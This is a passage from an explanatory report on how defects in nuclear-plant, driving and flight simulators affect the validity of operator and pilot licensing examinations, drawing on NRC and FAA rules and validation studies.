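The separation of the second and third steps matters because a simulator might match the plant closely and still be a poor place to examine people, or differ from it in many ways that don't affect them. Measuring fidelity alone couldn't show whether a simulator was suitable for examining people, because nobody knew how to convert an error in a reading into an error in a judgement about an operator.

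For the fidelity step, experienced operators and nuclear engineers choose up to ten critical displays for each task. Evaluators run the scenario and compare each display with a baseline, using the average error, the largest deviation and two other statistics. The best baseline is a recording from the reference plant. If none is available, they use a recording from a similar plant or the output of a detailed engineering model, and in some situations they prefer the model. Laughery and Carter reject operators' opinions as the main baseline for serious events, because most operators have seen few or none and would rely on guesswork and their training.

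Their reasoning is sound, but real plants rarely have serious accidents. For the scenarios that matter most, the baseline will therefore usually be another computer model, and the evaluators will be measuring how closely two simulations agree.

For the operator step, the method takes elements from two kinds of experiment. In one, trainees who have practised on the simulator go on to perform in the plant. In the other, called backward transfer, qualified plant operators perform on the simulator. If people who run the real plant well do badly on the simulator, the simulator is probably at fault. Backward transfer can therefore warn of false fails, but it gives little protection against false passes because qualified operators will also do well on a simulator that is too easy. To detect false passes, evaluators need to test people who lack the skill.

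Laughery and Carter allow performance in the simulator to differ from performance in the plant by up to 20%. They based this limit on the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can reliably tell apart only about five to nine levels of many kinds of stimulus, including levels of human performance. Five levels give steps of 20%. They call the criterion lax and say that it suits the poor state of performance measurement at the time. Examiners also need to know how large a difference would turn a pass into a fail, which the criterion does not establish. In the fast leak, a candidate who needs 112 seconds in the plant would need 134 in a simulator that slowed her by 20%, and would fail.

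A suggested improvement is to start from how often the evaluators are willing to reject an adequate simulator or accept an inadequate one. That would require knowing how reliable the performance measures are, which nobody knew.

In Laughery and Carter's approach, evaluators accept or reject the simulator one task at a time, and examiners would then draw their scenarios from the tasks it reproduces well. They chose this because the alternatives were to pass a simulator with known flaws or to reject one that was nearly perfect. They also saw a weakness in it. If one accident scenario behaves badly, the cause may be software that only that scenario uses, or an error in the plant model that has not shown up elsewhere. Evaluators often couldn't tell which, because manufacturers kept their software secret.

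In the monitoring step, the plant's staff test the simulator's hardware often and retest any task that a change to the plant might affect. If the plant has a real accident, they compare the records with the simulator and, if possible, have the operators who were on duty repeat the event on it. Laughery and Carter assume that validated software stays correct unless someone changes it. They admit they don't know how a change in one part affects the others.

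They also came to doubt the operator step. It would involve few people and cover mostly normal operations, because nobody can stage an accident in a working plant to see how operators perform. They wondered whether it was worth the cost and whether something closer to an opinion survey might do instead. Without this step, fidelity would be the main evidence, and they had rated fidelity analysis only 3 out of 5 as a way to assess a simulator for licensing. They gave 5 to an approach that follows people from the simulator to the plant, even without a comparison group.

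They thought the method needed a field trial before anyone adopted it. Today it is useful mostly as a way to frame the problem, because it calls for separate evidence that a simulator matches the plant and that people can be examined on it.

### Absolute and relative validity

Drivers are easier to study than reactor operators because researchers can test the same person in a simulator and on a road. Driving-simulator studies distinguish two standards of agreement. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the real system, for example if people drive at 48 km/h in both. It has relative validity if the values differ but the effects go in the same direction and are of similar size. For example, people might always drive 10 km/h faster in the simulator than on the road, but slow down by the same amount for a tunnel in both.

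Relative validity is enough for many conclusions. A highway engineer who wants to know which of two road layouts makes people slow down can use a simulator in which everybody drives faster than they would on a real road. But relative validity alone cannot support a conclusion about a fixed limit, such as "this candidate would have started the pumps within 120 seconds". Examiners could adjust the limit if they knew that the simulator slowed everyone by 20%, but they could learn that only by measuring people in the real plant.

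Researchers also use "relative validity" for two things that are easy to confuse. One is that conditions have the same effect in the simulator as on the road, as with the tunnel. The other is that people keep the same order, so that the best driver in the simulator is also the best on the road. The first can be true without the second, because everyone may slow down for tunnels in both settings even if the simulator can't show who drives well. A licensing examination judges individuals, so it needs at least the second kind, and it also needs accuracy near the pass mark.

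The evidence that driving simulators achieve absolute or relative validity is mixed. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that compared simulated driving directly with driving on a road, using measures such as average speed, position in the lane and number of errors. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third. The reviewers also criticised many studies for reporting too little about the simulator or the statistics.

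An earlier review by Mullen and three colleagues (2011) was more optimistic. It covered 33 studies, of which only six showed absolute validity, three of them for speed. Most of the others showed relative validity of some kind, which the reviewers judged sufficient for most research, training and assessment. They also advised researchers to validate each simulator for the particular behaviour and group of drivers being studied. That advice is hard to reconcile with their general judgement, and it is the safer guide for assessment.

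The evidence from a single study can be weaker than it looks. *A validation study of driving errors using a driving simulator* compared how 47 licensed drivers in Western Australia drove on the road and in a simulator. It found no statistical difference in mirror checking, observation to the sides and ahead, speed at intersections, or obeying traffic lights and stop signs. This is encouraging because the observers looked for the same behaviours in both places. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, and equal averages don't show that the same people made the errors in both settings. If ten drivers forget their mirrors on the road and a different ten forget them in the simulator, the averages match even though the simulator results don't identify which drivers make the error on the road.

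In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy (2020) looked at individual drivers. Thirty licensed drivers each completed three drives of about half an hour in varying order, one on the road and one in each of two simulators. On the road, a professional assessor recorded their faults under the rules of the Irish driving test. One simulator used a real car with a wide projected view, and the other used a desk with three computer screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Both simulators ran the same software and the same seven kinds of scenario, including a pedestrian stepping into the road and a car reversing out of a driveway.

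The car-based and desk-based simulators agreed well. Average speeds on open road were 48, 53 and 77 km/h at limits of 50, 60 and 100 km/h, with no reliable difference between the simulators. Drivers responded to brake lights more slowly in the car-based simulator (958 milliseconds against 842), but those who were quick in one simulator tended to be quick in the other (correlation 0.64).

The agreement and the sensible effects of speed limits did not carry over to the road. Groeger and Murphy found little relation between how people drove in the simulators and the faults the assessor recorded. The assessor was consistent, so careless marking is an unlikely explanation. More than half of these licensed drivers would have failed the test, and their driving in the simulators was little help in predicting which ones.

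If two simulators share software, their agreement is weak evidence that they match real driving, because any error in that software will appear in both. The same caution applies when nuclear engineers check a simulator against another model.

This result does not rule out simulator testing. With thirty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relation. The measures also differed, because the simulators recorded speeds, positions and reaction times in staged events, while the assessor counted faults such as poor observation on an ordinary route where no pedestrian may have stepped out. Groeger and Murphy think that driving consists of many largely separate skills, and their data fit this. Drivers who did well in one simulated scenario did not reliably do well in another, and on the road most types of fault were unrelated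 to each other. If they are right, a simulator can be accurate for braking and still be no use for assessing overtaking. Examiners would then have to validate the simulator for each task separately, as Laughery and Carter proposed for reactors.

### When more fidelity does not help

Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between a driving simulator's fidelity and its validity. In Groeger and Murphy's study, surrounding the simulator driver with a real car changed some measures slightly and left most unchanged.

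Added realism can do harm. *A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity* notes that several studies have linked improved fidelity to a greater likelihood of sickness. A nauseous driver brakes late for reasons unrelated to skill, so a more realistic picture could cause more false fails. Practice on an inadequate copy can also do harm, because an operator who has learned the wrong response has to unlearn it. Laughery and Carter cite work by the psychologist Charles Osgood which implies that such practice can be worse than none, depending on how the copy differs from the original.

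Studies of training give the clearest support for simple devices. Rankin and colleagues report that research has found no need for high fidelity in the early stages of training or for learning procedures. Laughery and Carter agree that people trained on low-fidelity devices often perform well on the real equipment. The fidelity a trainee needs also depends on what they already know, so PNNL, a US government laboratory, considered newcomers and experienced staff separately when it set fidelity requirements for a nuclear training simulator.

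These findings do not apply directly to examinations. A training device succeeds if it reduces the time people need to learn on the real equipment. It can leave things out because trainees will meet them later with an instructor nearby. A licensing examination has no such later stage. Laughery and Carter point out that examiners must be confident that someone who can run the simulator will run the real system correctly the first time, which requires a high correlation between the two performances. They expect this to require more fidelity than training does. They add that even the fidelity needed for training was poorly understood, and cite *Simulator Fidelity and Training Effectiveness*, a 1984 bibliography by Rankin and colleagues, as one of two reviews that show this.

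A photograph of a control panel can teach a beginner where the switches are as well as a working panel can. But if examiners used the photograph to decide who may operate a reactor, they would pass everyone who had memorised the layout, whether or not they could run the reactor.

Most evidence about tests themselves comes from outside simulation. Rankin and colleagues draw on studies of work-sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job. In one study from 1949, a typing test correlated 0.64 with supervisors' later ratings of typists, while a written test of clerical skills correlated 0.41. They infer that a simulator of the candidate's own plant makes a more valid examination than a generic one, and acknowledge that no study had tested this. The inference is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because the typing study compared doing the work with answering questions about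 it, and a generic simulator also requires candidates to do the work. The study provides little evidence on whether a more exact copy of the keyboard would have raised the correlation.

A direct test would examine the same people on a simple and an elaborate simulator, then compare both sets of pass-fail results with their performance on the real system. Groeger and Murphy came close to this with their road test. In a nuclear plant, that comparison would mean waiting for accidents, so examiners must rely on task analysis and what engineers can measure about the simulator.

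## How the US nuclear regulator treats simulator defects in operator examinations

On a real power station's simulator, the pressure gauge that shows every change 40 seconds late would be one of many listed faults. The station's engineers might find it when they test the simulator, NRC inspectors might ask about it, and examiners might have to decide how it affected an applicant's result. At most of these stages, the people in charge ask whether the defect could change what an operator does.

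### Why the NRC dropped certification

Before 1987, the NRC held that operating a simulator was not necessarily equivalent to operating a plant. In 1987 it began to require a simulator in every operating test. Each station had to either certify that its simulator met the rules or get the NRC's approval for it, and had to file test reports every four years. Eventually every licensed station had certified a simulator of its own plant.

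The NRC's *Operator License Eligibility and Use of Simulation Facilities in Operator Licensing* (2001) ended both certification and the routine reports. By then simulators had become more powerful and accurate, and the agency's staff had found the reports of minimal value, plausibly so, since an examiner could learn little about a gauge that failed last month from a report filed every four years. The old rule was also based on a kind of testing that the industry's newer standard had replaced, which discouraged stations from adopting the new standard.

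In *Revision of 10 CFR Part 55, "Operators' Licenses"*, Travers (2000) proposed to the NRC's commissioners that staff review and validate the scenarios for operating tests, and look at the simulator's test results and uncorrected faults "if needed". This replaced a certificate covering the whole simulator with a narrower claim, since a validated scenario shows only that the simulator can run that scenario properly.

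Twelve of the fifteen people and organisations that commented supported a change to the rule. One objector pointed out that the same rule allowed trainees to perform five required changes of reactor power or reactivity on a simulator instead of in the plant, so the NRC was relying more on simulators while asking for less paperwork about them. The NRC answered that only the reporting had changed, not the technical requirements for fidelity. That is true, but with less reporting, whether a defect is discovered depends on how well each station tests its own simulator and which records an inspector happens to sample.

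Another commenter proposed that applicants make three power changes on the real reactor wherever the simulator did not meet the fidelity guidelines. The agency declined because the commenter gave no basis for the proposal. The power changes would have added evidence from the real plant, but mostly about routine operation, and compensating for a defect in an accident scenario requires evidence about accidents.

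The resulting rule, still in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a station to test its simulator throughout the simulator's life and to keep each result for four years or until a newer one supersedes it. The station must also correct discrepancies, but the rule sets no deadline.

The penalties differ between these duties. If the NRC finds that a simulator doesn't show the expected plant response, or that the station has neglected its testing or examination security, the station can't use the simulator for operating tests until it fixes the problem. The NRC lists the duties to correct discrepancies and to disclose uncorrected test failures separately, as things a station must do in any case. The late gauge could therefore stay on the list for some time while the station kept using the simulator for operating tests, unless the NRC decided that the gauge kept the simulator from showing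 the expected plant response.

### Testing the simulator on the examination's own scenarios

The NRC explains what counts as adequate testing in Regulatory Guide 1.149, which endorses editions of the industry's simulator standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5. Revision 3 of the guide endorses the 1998 edition, and Revision 4 endorses the 2009 edition. The agency took comments on a draft of Revision 5 (DG-1384) until May 2026. The guide isn't binding, and a station may propose another method if it can justify it. The 2001 rule also let stations keep using an older edition of the standard, so two stations could both comply while testing their simulators quite differently.

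Under the 1985 edition, engineers tested each part of the plant model and each training capability separately. The 1998 edition moved towards scenario-based testing, in which engineers run the scenarios that instructors and examiners will use and check how the simulator behaves. They must test each scenario this way before anyone trains or is examined on it.

After meetings with the industry in 2003 and 2004, NRC staff published answers explaining why an old scenario might not qualify. Instructors had written such scenarios to judge operators, assuming that the simulator behaved like the plant. A station could have run one for years without comparing the simulator with anything, and examiners could even have come to expect a wrong response from the simulator.

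Because plant records of serious accidents are rare, the NRC accepted that detailed comparisons of plotted readings may be impractical deep into an emergency. It expected experts at least to confirm three things after a test run:

- The important readings moved in the expected direction.
- Every alarm and automatic action that the plant would have produced occurred.
- No alarm or automatic action occurred that the plant would not have produced.

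The late gauge meets all three, as well as the 2% tolerance for steady operation. An expert would have to check when the needle moved, not just which way, to find the defect that makes attentive applicants fail the fast leak.

Engineers don't have to repeat a scenario test if nothing that could alter the result has changed in the plant, the simulator or the procedures. This rule works well for software but less well for hardware, because a worn gauge can begin to stick without anyone modifying it.

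The records of these tests can also lack detail. For a scenario prepared for training or examinations, the NRC allows a station to list the important readings and alarms and assert that nothing unexpected happened. An inspector can't tell from that assertion whether the expert looked at the timing. In *Implementation of 10 CFR 55.46 "Simulation Facilities"*, a presentation on the 2001 rule, Vick and Goodman warn that a cover sheet is not enough and that the record must include the comparison of data.

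Sometimes a station learns that its simulator was wrong only when it buys a better model. The NRC was asked what to do when a new model predicts a different outcome from the old one for an accident with no plant data. Since either model could be wrong, the agency calls for a detailed engineering analysis. If the old model had serious errors, the station must find out how far operators learned the wrong responses, and retrain them if necessary. The NRC's answer covers only training, but the same discovery would weaken the evidence from every past examination that relied on the faulty part of the model. This applies mainly to passes, because operators who had learned the wrong response would have scored well.

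### How inspectors weigh an open discrepancy

Every two years, NRC inspectors review each station's programme for retesting its licensed operators, including the simulator. The NRC advises them to ask for a list of all open simulator discrepancies and those the station closed in the last twelve months. Inspectors also sample the simulator's performance tests, including at least two of major upsets and five of individual malfunctions.

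Vick and Goodman give inspectors a short flowchart to apply to each fidelity problem. The inspector asks whether the difference between plant and simulator could affect operators' actions. If so, the station receives a "Green" finding, the mildest grade, which means very low safety significance. Otherwise, there is no finding. The NRC treats a defect more seriously only if it led operators to disable safety equipment, or would have done so in normal operation or in an upset.

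The late gauge would probably earn a Green finding. An operator who practises with it may learn to ignore the gauge and wait for the alarm, which wastes time in the plant. A potential effect on operators' actions is enough for the finding, so the inspector doesn't need to show that anyone has acted on the habit.

This grade measures the danger to the plant and gives little information about whether a particular examination result is sound. A defect that makes good applicants fail may pose no danger, since it only keeps capable people away from the controls, but it can prevent somebody from getting a licence. Defects that help applicants may be overlooked, as they would be under the utility group's scoring formula, because the test in the flowchart's guidance is whether a difference could "negatively impact" operators' actions.

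Vick and Goodman also list the issues that early inspections under the 2001 rule raised. Most concern the scope of simulator testing, its acceptance criteria, lapses in carrying it out, poor documentation, and how stations decided which discrepancies to fix first. These problems matter to examiners because a short fault list may reflect poor testing rather than a good simulator.

### When the plant is still changing

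A working simulator can become inaccurate when the plant it models changes. The NRC considered a station that plans to modify its control room a few weeks before a licensing examination. The agency warned that leaving the simulator unchanged until after the examination could "call any licensing decision made using that simulator into question", because applicants might demonstrate skills that differ from those the plant now requires. To delay the update, the station would need the Commission's written approval, and its request should include steps to prevent or make up for any incorrect training that results.

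This is an unusually direct statement that a difference between simulator and plant can undermine a result. The danger it describes is mainly a false pass, since an applicant who has mastered the old panel on the simulator may reach for a switch that is no longer there in the plant.

At Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle power station in Georgia, the first American reactors of the AP1000 design, the company needed a simulator for operator examinations before the control-room design was complete. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* explains that the licensing route for these units allowed the company to commit to acceptance criteria for the control room in place of a finished design. Work to settle how operators would interact with the control room was still in progress, so the simulator could not yet qualify as a copy of the plant.

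The company, Southern Nuclear, asked the Commission to approve the simulator for examinations until it could qualify. The Code of Federal Regulations requires such a request to include a description of the components and how each part of the test would use them, the performance tests and their results, and the arrangements for keeping the examination secure. To approve the request, the Commission must find the simulator and its proposed use suitable for that plant's operating tests.

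The Commission can learn from these requirements what exists now, but not how the finished control room will differ from the provisional one. An applicant who passes has shown they can run the provisional version. The strength of that result as support for a licence to run the finished plant depends on which displays and controls the designers later change, and whether the tested tasks use them. If the designers move a switch that applicants need within a time limit, the pass becomes weaker evidence, but a change to a rarely used display may not matter.

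The NRC also distinguishes two kinds of fault that a new station has to track. A simulator performance discrepancy is a fault in the simulator. A human engineering discrepancy is a problem with the design that operators have to use, such as a confusing display. A faithful simulator reproduces the confusing display, and an applicant who misreads it there may well misread it in the plant. A fail for that reason is therefore a fair prediction of the applicant's performance in the plant until the designers improve the display.

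Like simulators, the procedures used in examinations can become outdated. The NRC's 2021 manual for examiners, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021), allows a station to "freeze" its procedures at one version for training and examinations, but applicants still see the current version when they work in the control room. Confusion between the two versions has contributed to failures in the written examination, where applicants who may have known the plant well answered from the wrong one.

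At least once, a station trained and tested its applicants on new emergency procedures before adopting them. The NRC delayed their licences until the procedures took effect. It could keep the test results because they were good evidence of how the applicants would operate the plant under the new procedures. This remedy works only when the difference between the test and the plant is temporary and its end date is known.

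### Preparing the scenarios

NRC staff begin arranging an examination with the station about seven months in advance. The material examiners need includes lists of the simulator's modelling limits and problems, its known but uncorrected test discrepancies, and its significant differences from the plant. The NRC requires the station to have the lists of discrepancies and differences ready when examiners visit to try out the scenarios, usually about five weeks before the test. The station must make both lists available again when the operating tests begin, because the simulator may have developed new faults by then or had old ones fixed.

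If the late gauge is on the list, examiners can ask the station to repair it or choose the slow leak, in which the delay doesn't affect whether an applicant starts the pumps in time. If it isn't on the list, they are most likely to find it during validation, when they run each scenario on the simulator to check that it works as intended. The station usually does this first, and the examination team repeats it during the visit. Examiners also choose which readings the simulator records during the test, and how often. Recording both the displayed and the calculated pressure would expose the delay, but someone has to think to request both.

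Validation is less likely to catch simulator defects when the people running the scenario know what will happen. A validator who expects a leak may start the pumps as soon as the alarm sounds, finish without difficulty, and never notice that the gauge moved late. The run then confirms that the scenario can be completed, but not that the simulator gives applicants the cues they would have in the plant.

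Each scenario must contain at least two critical tasks, which are actions that operators must perform correctly for the safety of the plant and the public. To qualify as critical, a task must have four elements:

- A cue, such as an alarm or a reading, tells operators that they need to act.
- Feedback shows them what their action, or their failure to act, is doing to the plant.
- A success path exists, so that operators can complete the task in that scenario.
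- A measurable standard fixes the point at which they have failed.

The NRC explains that a standard such as "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" fails the last requirement because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still satisfy it. Examiners need a lower limit, preferably a point at which the plant severely strains or loses a safety function. If no such point exists, they can agree with the station on a reasonable time.

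These four elements also provide a way to test whether a defect matters. In the fast leak, the late gauge delays the cue so much that even an attentive applicant working at a normal, competent speed misses the time limit. The task therefore no longer qualifies as critical, and failure to complete it should not count as a critical failure. In the slow leak, the delay spoils the feedback after the pumps start.

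The station or the NRC also prepares a spare scenario in case one of the planned ones doesn't work as intended. Without a spare, examiners who stopped a faulty scenario would have to postpone the test or grade applicants on too little evidence.

### When the simulator misbehaves during a test

The NRC tells examiners to consider the simulator inoperative if any of these things happens:

- The simulated plant gains or loses mass or energy for no physical reason, its logic behaves erratically, or the panels show readings that nobody can explain.
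- Unplanned and unexplained events draw the applicants away from the expected responses.
- The simulator freezes by itself or warns that it has gone beyond the limits of its model.
- The person running the simulator reports that part of the software has stopped.

Each of these symptoms is a reason to stop the scenario. The chief examiner must then determine, case by case, whether the fault affected the applicants' performance or an examiner's ability to assess it. A gauge that misleads an applicant affects performance, while a display that fails on the examiners' side may make the performance impossible to grade without affecting it. The list of symptoms doesn't help in judging a small effect, such as a frozen display that delayed an applicant by ten seconds.

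All four symptoms are fairly easy to notice. The late gauge would produce none of them unless an examiner happened to notice that the alarm had sounded before the needle moved. Otherwise, everyone in the room would think the scenario was running normally and the applicant was slow. The rules for stopping a test therefore protect well against a simulator that breaks down, but much less well against one that is slightly wrong throughout.

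After a scenario, examiners ask follow-up questions about what an applicant did or failed to do, and the answers may help show whether a simulator defect affected the applicant's performance. For example, an applicant who responded late might say, "I was watching the pressure and it hadn't moved." If the record of the display confirms this, the answer is good evidence that the gauge caused the delay. However, applicants have reason to make excuses, and an answer can also reveal a misunderstanding that lowers the mark.

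Examiners can't check the applicant's reply against a recording of the test, because the NRC forbids stations to make video or audio recordings of operating tests, for reasons that include examination security and uniform conditions. The remaining evidence is the examiners' notes, the applicant's answers, and the simulator's charts and logs. The charts and logs can show what the plant model did and when a switch moved, but they are much weaker evidence of where the applicant was looking, which examiners often need to know when a display was faulty.

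After engineers repair the simulator, the chief examiner can replace the scenario, resume it at a particular event, or restart it from the beginning. The NRC tells examiners not to use the simulator's "backtrack" function, which returns it to an earlier moment, because this may introduce new software errors and affect the recorded data. The simulated plant must be fairly stable and at a definite step in the procedure, and applicants must have time to get used to its condition again.

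A restart repeats events that the applicants have already seen, so someone who should fail may pass. The agency guards against this risk elsewhere by requiring every scenario to be new or significantly changed, which prevents applicants from rehearsing it. Resuming from a later event avoids the repetition, but examiners must then decide how to treat performance from before the stop. A replacement scenario avoids both problems if it tests the same skills.

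The NRC also sets a minimum number of events for each applicant. A reactor operator, for example, must respond to four instrument or component failures and two major upsets. If a simulator fault removes one of these events, examiners can run part of the spare scenario to reach the minimum. After each scenario, they must also decide whether how it ran invalidated any critical task, and run another scenario if needed. This protects against false passes as well as false fails, because an applicant who never faced an event can't receive credit for it.

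If engineers can't promptly solve a problem with the simulator, the chief examiner consults the station and a supervisor at the NRC so that managers can decide whether to conduct the test. They may have to reschedule it.

The operating test also includes shorter, separate tasks, for which the rules allow a simpler remedy. If the simulator's set-up doesn't match the task description, the examiner should stop and correct it where necessary. But if an applicant can complete the task with different values, the examiner can keep the result and check the response against the conditions actually present. For example, an applicant may have to recommend protective action for the public when the simulator shows the wrong wind direction. The recommendation will differ from the answer key, but the applicant may have reasoned correctly from the wind on the display.

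### How a defect enters the mark

After the test, examiners look for performance deficiencies, which are actions, omissions or statements that show a lack of ability or understanding when judged against an established standard. They assign each deficiency to one or two "rating factors", which are aspects of a broader competency such as operating the plant's controls.

Each rating factor starts with 3 points. Examiners deduct 1 point for an ordinary deficiency, 2 for a significant one, such as causing an avoidable automatic shutdown, and 3 for failing to complete a critical task. The rules for communication are more lenient. Examiners then multiply each factor's score by its weight and add the results to get a grade between 0 and 3 for the competency. To pass, an applicant generally needs more than 1.8 in every competency. An applicant with two critical deficiencies fails regardless of the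 grades.

NRC examiners mark a factor "not observed" if they had no basis for grading it, for example because the simulator malfunctioned. The factor then has no weight, and the remaining weights increase so that they still add up to 1.

The choice between a deficiency and "not observed" can decide the result. Suppose a competency has three factors weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (invented for this example), and an applicant starts the pumps late in the fast leak but does everything else perfectly. The late start counts against the factor weighted 0.4.

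| How examiners classify the late start | Score for that factor | Competency grade | Above 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical deficiency | 0 | 1.8 | No |
| Significant deficiency | 1 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Ordinary deficiency | 2 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Not observed, because the gauge was faulty | None | 3.0 | Yes |

If the examiners don't know the gauge is faulty, one late start is enough to fail the applicant. If they know and mark the factor "not observed", the applicant gets full marks for the competency, a 3.0 based entirely on other skills. Neither grade shows whether the applicant can start the pumps in time, so examiners need another scenario to test that.

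If more than one factor in a competency, or more than two factors overall, went unobserved, NRC examiners must inform managers and consult the licensing office about whether the test still supports a decision. This rule ignores how much each factor weighs, so a single unobserved factor can remove 0.4 of a competency without triggering the consultation, and that factor may be the most important one for safety.

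Examiners also rewrite the scenario documents to show what happened, discarding events that didn't run and adding any unplanned events that occurred. A grade should therefore be based on the scenario the applicants faced, and a later reviewer can see where it departed from the plan.

Examiners may identify a new critical task after the scenario is over if an applicant's action, or failure to act, put the safety of the plant at risk. A rule like this is necessary because nobody can list every dangerous mistake in advance. But if the new task arose from an unplanned event caused by a defect, the examiners are setting the standard for a situation that nobody validated. They can still apply the same four checks as before the test, because the new task must also have a cue, feedback, a success path and a measurable standard.

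Applicants work in crews, so one defect can affect several results. The chief examiner has to make sure that examiners grade the same deficiency consistently for everyone involved. An applicant also remains accountable for an error that a colleague corrected. If a faulty gauge misleads one operator and another notices in time, examiners still have to ask what caused the first operator's deficiency.

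### Challenging a result

An applicant who fails can ask NRC staff for an informal review or demand a hearing. By then the simulator has run other scenarios and engineers may have repaired the fault, so the challenge depends on saved records. The NRC asks stations to keep the simulator's original data until it has decided every licence application from that examination and any hearings have ended. If an applicant showed possible deficiencies, examiners should also ask for copies of the relevant charts and logs before anyone resets the simulator.

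These arrangements can correct false fails but leave false passes in place. If engineers discover a year after an examination that the simulated pumps were too strong, the regulator will already have issued the licences, and the station may have deleted the data showing which candidates relied on the pumps.

A simulator fault can also come to light while a challenge is under way. Examiners may then be tempted to reinterpret the test, for example by deciding that a spoiled scenario actually tested how applicants cope with bad instruments. *Smith* (LBP-14-02), a 2014 decision by an NRC licensing board, is relevant to such reinterpretation, although it did not concern a simulator defect. The board based its decision on unequal grading and a departure from the validated scenario.

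Both problems could arise with the late gauge. If examiners excuse one applicant's delay because of the gauge but count it against another who faced the same scenario, they grade the same evidence in two ways. If they say afterwards that the leak tested cross-checking, they rely on a scenario that nobody validated for that purpose, with cues and a time limit chosen to test something else. They could still use the record to support a narrower conclusion, such as that the applicant knew which pumps to start, as long as they apply it to everyone who took the scenario. To test whether an applicant cross-checks instruments, they would have to decide how a competent operator should respond to a gauge failure, then run the test again with one inserted on purpose.

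## How aviation regulators treat simulators with broken components

When part of a flight simulator has failed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibits using the simulator to test any manoeuvre that depends on that part, but allows it to stay in use for other manoeuvres.

A wrong decision about a broken part can have serious consequences, because the simulator may be the only place where anyone tests the pilot. When the FAA (2006) adopted its current simulator rules, it noted that some pilots can do 100% of their required training, testing and checking in a sufficiently advanced device. If one of them gets a false pass, no examiner will catch the mistake in the real aircraft.

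### The rule, clause by clause

The rule is section 60.25 of the US aviation regulations. It belongs to Part 60, *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*. The section has three clauses.

The first clause forbids anyone to "knowingly use or allow the use of" a simulator for a manoeuvre, procedure or task if a component needed to complete it satisfactorily is missing, malfunctioning or inoperative. It also forbids misrepresenting what the simulator can do. The rule applies only when the session counts towards an official training, testing or experience requirement. Because of the word "knowingly", an examiner who did not know that a warning device was dead has not broken the rule, but the test is no better as evidence than if the examiner had known.

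The second clause gives the sponsor, the airline or training centre responsible for the simulator, 30 calendar days to repair or replace the component, unless the FAA requires or authorises something else. This deadline also covers parts that the simulator needs to meet its Statement of Qualification, the certificate that states its level and permitted tasks. Even before the deadline, the simulator may not be used for the affected task from the moment somebody knows about the fault until it is fixed.

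The third clause requires a current list of broken components to be available to users in or beside the simulator. The discrepancy log can serve as this list. Section 60.20 requires instructors, examiners and the people who inspect the simulator before use to log every discrepancy they find, but only at the end of the inspection or session. If a crew finds a dead display in the first ten minutes of a four-hour session, the log may therefore not show it until the session ends.

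Under the FAA's advisory notes, the sponsor meets its responsibility by telling the user "fairly and accurately" what is broken. The instructor or examiner then judges whether the task needs the broken part. Examiners are well placed to judge this because they know what they want to test, but they may know much less about how the simulator works. They also have a reason to be lenient about the defect if the candidate has already arrived.

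A simulator can also lose its qualification altogether. Under section 60.27 this happens automatically in four situations:

- The sponsor doesn't meet the minimum requirements for using the simulator.
- The sponsor doesn't carry out the required inspections.
- Somebody moves the simulator and installs it elsewhere, regardless of distance.
- The master file of its test results is missing for more than 30 days.

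Each of the four removes a reason to believe that the simulator still matches the aircraft, so it casts doubt on both passes and fails. None of them is a broken part. If the FAA itself finds that a simulator no longer meets the standards, a slower procedure applies. The sponsor gets at least seven days to respond, and the loss of qualification normally takes effect at least 30 days after the final notice. In an emergency, the FAA can act immediately.

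### Deciding whether a task needs the broken part

In Guidance Bulletin 08-01, the FAA's *Missing, Malfunctioning, or Inoperative (MMI) Component Reporting* (2013), the agency gives sponsors three questions to ask about each discrepancy:

1. Does it affect the Statement of Qualification, or require a change to it?
2. Does it affect the simulator's performance or handling, including any result outside the permitted tolerance in a routine test against aircraft data?
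3. Does it affect a task that people train for or take tests on in this simulator?

If the answer to any of the questions is "yes", the discrepancy counts as a broken component under the rule. The second question is important because it extends the rule from dead screens and snapped switches to errors in the simulated physics. The third question is for flight training staff, who know how pilots perform the task.

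The FAA exempts two kinds of discrepancy from its reporting system: errors in the picture of an airport that leave the airport usable, and minor differences from the aircraft's layout that don't harm training or testing. Sponsors must use their judgement about intermittent faults. The agency says a single glitch may not count but several may. That is sensible for maintenance, but a single glitch during a simulated engine failure can still spoil a candidate's result.

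If a repair will take more than 30 days, the sponsor reports it and may keep operating the simulator while the FAA considers the report, which should take no more than five business days. The agency looks at the restrictions the sponsor has imposed, or the sponsor's reasons for imposing none. Some sponsors don't have to report because the FAA has accepted their system for deciding which faults to repair first. A part can therefore stay broken for months, during which the validity of test results depends on whether somebody restricted the right tasks.

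The bulletin is still current. Its seventh revision took effect in July 2013, and the FAA still lists the bulletin on its *National Simulator Program (NSP)* page and in its separate list of bulletins, *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification (FSTD)*. Some details are dated. For example, the bulletin directs sponsors to report long repairs on the simulator's evaluation report, but the NSP page now also offers a dedicated reporting form from 2021. The bulletin is guidance, so sponsors may propose another method.

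### A failed side window

Suppose the screen outside the captain's left window in a Level C simulator goes dark an hour before a check ride, the flight test a pilot must pass to gain or keep a qualification. Level C is the second-highest of four simulator levels. The examiner has planned three tasks for a candidate in the captain's seat.

| Task | What the candidate needs to see | May it go ahead? |
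|---|---|---|
| Instrument approach with one engine out | The instruments, then the runway ahead | Yes |
| Landing in a crosswind | The runway ahead, and perhaps the ground to the side | Probably |
| Circling approach, turning left | The runway, to the left for much of the turn | No |

In a circling approach, the pilot flies around the airport at low height to land on a different runway, and must keep the airport in sight. If the simulator's left window is dark, a good captain may lose sight of the runway and correctly abandon the approach. Marking this as a failure would be a false fail. If the examiner instead calls out where the runway is, a candidate who can't judge the turn may get a false pass.

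In the bulletin, the FAA advises limiting captains in a simulator with this same fault to circling approaches in which they can keep the required visual contact through the forward screens. It would allow the other tasks normally done on a Level C device. The restricted approaches may be adequate for practice, but a route chosen to keep the runway in front leaves out part of what the examiner wanted to test.

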